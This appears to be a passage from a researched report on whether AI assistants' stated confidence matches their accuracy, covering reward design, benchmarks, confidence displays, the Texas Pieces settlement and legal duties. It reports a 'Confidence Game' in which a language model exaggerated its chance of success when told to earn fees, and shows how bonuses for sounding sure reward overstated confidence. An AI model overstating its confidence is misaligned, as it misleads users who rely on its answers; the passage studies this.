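Calibration seems to do little harm to general usefulness. Leng and colleagues tested their models on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, two sets of tasks for chatbots. MT-Bench scores hardly changed. On Arena-Hard, three of the four calibrated versions scored lower than ordinary ones, by up to 0.9 points on a 100-point scale. Neither test measures how users react to an assistant that often states 60% confidence.

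If rivals don't adopt this training, its biggest disadvantage for a developer is probably how users react. Someone comparing two equally accurate assistants would notice that one often admits doubt while the other always sounds sure. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, the hedges that most improved people's accuracy also made them less keen to use the system. The developer might lose such users before they had seen enough errors to appreciate the warnings.

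### Where calibrated confidence earns money

Customers who track errors have a reason to pay for calibration. Suppose, as in the opening example, that a check costs $20 and an uncaught error costs $200. Two assistants are each right on 80 of 100 answers. The first claims 95% confidence every time. The second claims 98% confidence on 50 answers and gets 49 right, then claims 62% on the remaining 50 and gets 31 right.

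| How the customer uses the assistant | Checks | Uncaught errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the overconfident assistant | 0 | 20 | $4,000 |
| Distrusts the overconfident assistant and checks everything | 100 | 0 | $2,000 |
| Uses the calibrated assistant and checks the doubtful half | 50 | 1 | $1,200 |

Even a customer who knows that the first assistant exaggerates would save $800 by switching. Real savings would be smaller with a model like the one in Damani and colleagues' paper, because it separates right answers from wrong ones much less cleanly.

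The value of accurate confidence is easiest to see in business software that sorts documents, routes messages or hands difficult jobs to people. Some companies are already pursuing it. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) describes Jev, a model that the company TypeSafe trained with what it calls reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions. The details of the training are not public. Hathidara, who works at the software company SAP, has studied when agents should hand over to a person.

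Developers can also benefit from calibration without showing users the model's confidence. Damani and colleagues had their model answer each question several times and weighted each answer by its stated confidence, which produced more accurate final answers than a simple majority vote. A company could use this method and still present the winning answer without hedging, so its product would remain overconfident even though the model was well calibrated.

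### When sounding sure also pays

A calibration reward makes honesty the best policy only if nothing else rewards confidence. Suppose a developer combines it with a bonus for sounding sure, because users or a reward model prefer that. If the bonus is b times the stated confidence, the average reward becomes

p² − (q − p)² + bq

The expected reward is highest when q = p + b/2. With a bonus of 0.2, the model maximizes its reward by adding 10 percentage points to its true estimate, up to 100%. This requires an accurate estimate, so making the model's estimates more accurate would not remove the exaggeration. A heavier Brier penalty would reduce the exaggeration, but it would also make the model more likely to give up on hard questions unless the developer also raised the reward for right answers.

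The developer could introduce a similar bias through the scoring rule. Tan and colleagues constructed a family of rewards under which a model always earns the highest expected reward by stating its true confidence, but a slight overstatement is penalised less than an equally slight understatement. In theory, a perfectly trained model would be calibrated under any of these rewards, but the models trained with rewards more lenient toward overstatement tended to be more overconfident. A company could truthfully say that its reward favours honest reporting and still release a model that overstates its confidence.

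A model trained to report its confidence honestly can also face different incentives once deployed. In the Confidence Game, a language model that had been told its true chance of success still exaggerated it when instructed to earn fees. That model had not had the kind of training Damani and colleagues describe. Testing a model with that training in the same game would show whether it still reports honestly when gaining a user's trust earns money.

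## Published accuracy records, confidence displays and legal liability

A developer that trains for calibration can still lose business if customers prefer a confident tone. Any of three measures could change that: published accuracy records, which expose errors before people choose an assistant; confidence displays, which mark doubtful answers; and legal liability, which makes companies pay for misleading claims. All three cost money, and companies can find ways around all of them.

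### Full Fact's benchmark

A public accuracy record could supply the feedback that most chatbot users lack. In the second experiment by Jones and colleagues, students who were never told the right answers kept following an assistant that was always wrong. Their own judgement was a poor substitute for feedback, because they had answered 49% of the survey questions correctly with an average confidence of 64%.

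The British fact-checking charity Full Fact began publishing such a record in October 2026. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers ten weeks in which staff put the same questions to leading chatbots every day. They marked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. The trade site Disrupts reports in *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* that five models were tested. The Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber names Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok in *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, which appears to cover the same test.

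Full Fact scored the answers on factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Transparency covers expressing uncertainty, citing good sources, acknowledging limitations and separating fact from opinion. A chatbot that cites sources could therefore score fairly well on transparency even if it states doubtful claims as if they were certain. None of the five criteria compares stated confidence with accuracy, so the scores do not measure calibration.

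The chatbots answered many questions accurately, and none repeated the central misinformation behind the more sensitive civic questions. But they sometimes presented outdated figures or policies as current, and several gave a single answer where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. In a few cases a chatbot was clearly inconsistent, and one abandoned a coherent answer.

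Full Fact did not measure calibration, but repeating the same questions daily could reveal some overconfidence. Suppose a chatbot gives one figure for a welfare payment on 60% of days and another on the other 40%, while the true amount stays the same. It can be right on at most 60% of days. If readers take its unhedged answers to be 95% certain, it is overconfident by at least 35 percentage points on that question, whatever the true amount is. This method misses overconfidence in a chatbot that gives the same wrong answer every day.

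The benchmark's 22 questions are too few to measure accuracy precisely. A chatbot that answered 18 correctly could plausibly have a true accuracy of anywhere from about 61% to 93% on similar questions. Asking the same questions daily for ten weeks would produce 1,540 answers, but still on only 22 topics. The 9-point average gap that Michael and colleagues found between confidence and accuracy would be hard to detect with so few topics.

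An accuracy record that does not track certainty separately cannot show whether a system sounds less sure on the subjects where it is less accurate. In a test of health advice described in BMJ (2026), researchers put 250 questions to five chatbots, which did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. The answers sounded confident throughout, with few caveats and only two refusals, so a reader could not have told the stronger subjects from the weaker ones by tone.

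Full Fact does the testing instead of the developers, and marking answers by hand takes a lot of work. The charity publishes its questions and model answers so that others can audit the results, but developers could use them to correct those 22 answers and leave the chatbot just as overconfident about everything else. Keeping the questions secret would prevent this but make the charity's marking harder for outsiders to check. A developer can also replace a model soon after a bad result and argue that the record no longer applies.

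### Whether buyers use accuracy records

When the consumer organisation Which? scored AI tools on consumer questions, ChatGPT, the most used tool in its survey, came second from bottom with 64%, while the less well-known Perplexity came top with 71%. This suggests that accuracy does not decide which tool people use, but people had chosen their tools before they could have seen these scores. A seven-point difference may also matter less to them than price, habit or features. Researchers could test whether published scores change behaviour by showing Which?'s results to a random half of a group of users and counting how many in each half switch tools.

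Few people seem to compare chatbots for themselves. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. About 95% sometimes verified what a chatbot told them, most often by looking for more information online. The two least common methods were comparing answers from several chatbots and asking the chatbot how confident it was.

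Chatbot users who often notice errors tend to trust chatbots less. According to YouGov's *One in nine Britons who use AI for factfinding*, 21% of fact-finding users who often encountered hallucinations rated their trust in chatbots at 6 or more out of 10, compared with 35% of those who rarely or never did. Seeing errors may reduce trust, or trusting users may check less and so find fewer errors, as happened when people had to pay to check confident advisers. In *AI chatbots* (2026), a survey of 1,500 people by the security company F-Secure, 35.5% of users said they rarely or never checked answers that sounded confident.

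Records may therefore have more influence on professional buyers, journalists and developers than on the public. *A benchmark for AI to build trust*, from the charity Full Fact, lists institutions and professionals who hold technology companies to account among its intended readers. A hospital choosing one system for thousands of staff can spend time studying a record that an individual would ignore. Developers may also respond to a published score before any customer does, as they do to rankings, so the choice of scoring rule matters even if the public never reads the results.

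### What a confidence display changes

A confidence display would put the warning beside the answer, so users wouldn't have to look up an accuracy record. Warren and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen and Meta tested several designs on 5,151 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about caring for a snake plant, a block's acceleration or the dose of a blood-pressure drug.

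Some participants saw only the answer, and others also saw icons for its sources. The rest saw a high or low confidence level, shown as a short label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence with source icons. The researchers assigned the confidence levels regardless of whether the answer was right. Participants rated the chatbot, learned whether the answer was correct, and rated the chatbot again. The table covers participants who saw a confidence level. All ratings are on a five-point scale.

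| What participants saw | Perceived accuracy before learning the truth | Change in trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 3.77 | +0.45 |
| Wrong answer | 3.62 | −1.42 |
| High confidence | 3.77 | −0.57 |
| Low confidence | 3.62 | −0.41 |

Before participants learned whether the answers were right, a high confidence level raised an answer's perceived accuracy by 0.15 points, about as much as being right did. Participants were evidently poor at spotting the errors, even though one wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day.

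The design of the display also made small differences at first. Participants trusted the chatbot most when they saw a short confidence label and least when they saw a percentage, although most of the people the researchers had interviewed said they preferred percentages. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the type of display no longer significantly affected their trust or overall impression.

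Trust fell 0.15 points further after high confidence than after low confidence. Warren and colleagues treat this as a sign that confident errors are especially damaging. However, high confidence had also made a better first impression. If it raised initial trust about as much as it raised perceived accuracy, the two groups would have ended with about the same level of trust. An overconfident chatbot would then have lost only its early advantage. Confident advisers in the study by Sah and colleagues did lose more than that, but they had been wrong five times in a row.

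The effect may also have vanished only because participants learned the truth within minutes. On questions like the one about the lease, the first impression could last. Confidence displays could therefore matter most on questions where users are least likely to catch a false display.

The study measured only opinions. Participants made no decisions and could not click on anything, so the study cannot show whether a low-confidence label leads people to check an answer. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person hedges did make people search more.

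### What people take "confidence" to mean

Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight AI users aged 16 to 29. All of them wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some read a percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others read it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already verified the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Several switched between interpretations during their interview.

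These interpretations lead to different decisions. Suppose an answer about a medicine contains 20 claims and carries the label "85% confident". A reader who thinks that 85% of the claims are accurate expects three errors and looks for them. A reader who takes 85% as the chance that the whole answer is right expects most such answers to contain no errors. A reader who thinks the label means the system has already checked its work has no reason to look for errors. A company could calibrate the figure perfectly under one interpretation and still mislead readers who use another.

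Sources might avoid this problem, since a user can read them without interpreting a number. In the experiment, participants rated whether they had enough information to judge the answer. Those who saw source icons with a sentence about confidence gave the highest ratings, averaging 3.50, compared with 3.34 for those who saw a confidence bubble. But the icons were part of a screenshot, so they gave participants no evidence to inspect. Real links help only people who open them, and *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through.

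A company that adds a confidence display pays for the extra computation and may lose customers to a rival whose system never expresses doubt. It can avoid losing them by labelling almost everything "high confidence", or by using that label for any answer with a better than even chance of being right. A law that required a display without testing it could make overconfidence more profitable, because a false label makes answers seem more accurate. Regulators would need to sample answers from each confidence level and compare their accuracy with a published definition of that level. A company could pass such a test by labelling every answer with the system's average accuracy, so regulators would also have to check that answers with higher confidence labels were right more often.

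### Texas and the claim of one error in 100,000

Laws against misleading advertising already apply to some claims about AI accuracy. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general announced a settlement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals had supplied it with patient data, according to Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement*. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000, which is the same limit.

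The attorney general alleged that these figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived the hospitals. Pieces denied breaking the law or misrepresenting its error rate. Texas's general consumer protection statute bans false, misleading or deceptive trade practices, so the state did not need a special AI law, as Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024) explains. Pieces paid nothing but accepted continuing obligations, which include disclosure requirements, according to WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General’s Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024). For example, if the company advertises a measure of accuracy, it must explain what the measure means and how it calculated it.

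A hospital could hardly have tested the original claim. To support a rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence, it would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations. If the true rate were ten times higher, a hospital that checked 1,000 summaries would still have about a 90% chance of finding none. When customers cannot verify a number, exaggerating it has few consequences for the seller until somebody with legal powers asks for the evidence.

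The settlement is weak evidence that liability deters exaggeration. No court decided whether the figures were false, and an agreement without a payment may not worry a larger company. The settlement also concerned what the company told buyers about its product, not how certain each summary sounded. A vendor could avoid the same trouble by advertising no error rate, while its software continued to state doubtful facts without hedging. If vendors face legal risk only when they publish a rate, this kind of enforcement could leave buyers with less information. Requiring every vendor to publish a rate, calculated in a standard way, would remove the advantage of publishing nothing.

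States have since brought much larger cases against OpenAI. Eight attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, after Florida had done so in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that they accuse it of presenting ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that their allegations include dangerous medical advice. Most of the allegations concern other harms, such as encouraging delusions. The cases are relevant to overconfidence only where they concern whether ChatGPT's advice was as reliable as OpenAI had led users to believe.

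### A legal duty to tell the truth

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, propose a duty that would cover the answers themselves. They are concerned with careless speech, their term for plausible, confident answers that contain inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. A single such answer may do too little harm for anyone to sue, but they worry that many small errors together degrade science, education and public knowledge.

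They examined European human rights law and several EU laws and proposals on AI, online platforms and product liability, and found only limited, sector-specific duties to tell the truth. They argue that providers of both specialised and general-purpose language models should have to reduce careless speech, and that the public should have a say in how providers align their models with the truth. They draw on the duties of scientists, teachers, archives and libraries, and on a German case about defamatory suggestions from Google's autocomplete.

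In the German case, the court held that Google could be responsible for an unlawful suggestion once somebody had reported it to the company, but did not require Google to check every suggestion in advance. A similar rule for chatbots would cover a false statement that many people see and somebody reports, but it would do little about an error in one private conversation, which the user may never notice.

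A duty to be truthful also differs from a duty to be calibrated. An assistant that gives 100 answers at 80% confidence and gets 80 right has described its reliability accurately, despite making 20 errors. If the law treated every error as a breach, developers would have a reason to withhold all 100 answers, including the 80 correct ones. Accepting a warning as a defence would instead encourage them to attach one to every answer.

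### When every answer carries a warning

The company has an incentive to warn about everything because each warning costs it little. In the opening example, an uncaught error costs the user $200 and a check costs $20. Suppose the law makes the company pay the $200 unless it has warned the user, and each warning costs the company 50 cents in lost business. The company then gains by warning whenever the chance of error is above 0.25%, because 0.25% of $200 is 50 cents. The user wants a warning only when that chance is above 10%. The company would choose the user's threshold only if each warning cost it $20, as much as a check costs the user.

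Putting a warning on every answer doesn't help users tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. If 20 of 100 answers are wrong and all 100 carry a warning, an answer with a warning has a 20% chance of being wrong, which is what the user would have assumed without it. If the company instead puts warnings on only 30 answers, including 15 of the wrong ones, an answer with a warning has a 50% chance of being wrong and one without has about a 7% chance, so the user knows which answers to check.

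In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, for example, one medical answer gave the usual starting dose of labetalol, 100 mg twice a day, and the other gave 500 mg. Both ended by advising the reader to consult a healthcare professional, which is sensible but could not help anyone tell the right dose from one five times too high. Participants trusted the medical answers less than the others, perhaps because of the subject or perhaps because only those answers always carried this advice. Such general distrust reduces reliance on right answers as well as wrong ones.

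Lawmakers could limit the problem by allowing a warning as a defence only if it was informative. A company would have to show that the answers it had marked as doubtful were wrong much more often than the rest. This would require a large sample of graded answers, which small developers might struggle to afford. Regulators would also have to choose the questions, since a company could otherwise pick those where its warnings happened to work well.

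### What developers have promised

Leading developers have voluntarily published commitments on uncertainty. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. Versions from 2025 ranked outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Fein and colleagues propose the same ranking for reward models, but without the "no answer" option. In October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency, and retired much of its detailed style guidance.

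Ranking the outcomes does not determine when a model should hedge, because that also depends on the scores. If a developer scores the five outcomes, from best to worst, as 1, 0.9, 0, −0.5 and −1, the model does best to hedge whenever its chance of being right is between about 36% and 83%. If the scores are 1, 0.5, 0, −0.5 and −0.6, it does best never to hedge, and to answer plainly whenever that chance is above 37.5%. Both sets of scores follow the ranking, but the second would produce an assistant that states guesses as facts even when they have only a 50% chance of being right.

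Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which sets out the character and values the company wants its models to have, says Claude should be calibrated and open about its confidence. This is closer to a testable standard because calibration has a definition, but it doesn't specify which questions a tester should use or how large an error would count as failure.

Outsiders can check some of this. They can ask a model to state its confidence as a percentage and compare that with its accuracy, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues did for Claude Opus 4.6. They can also count how often a model guesses when it lacks the answer, which the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate measures. A model could do well on the first test and still guess too often, so neither test alone shows whether a developer has kept its promise.

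Outsiders generally cannot see which answers a company rewarded in training, or whether it rejected a better calibrated version because users liked it less. Both documents describe how a company wants its models to behave, and that description can be true even if a model behaves differently. Texas could challenge Pieces because the company had advertised a specific error rate. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic commits in these documents to a maximum calibration error or hallucination rate, so a regulator would find it much harder to prove that either had broken a promise.
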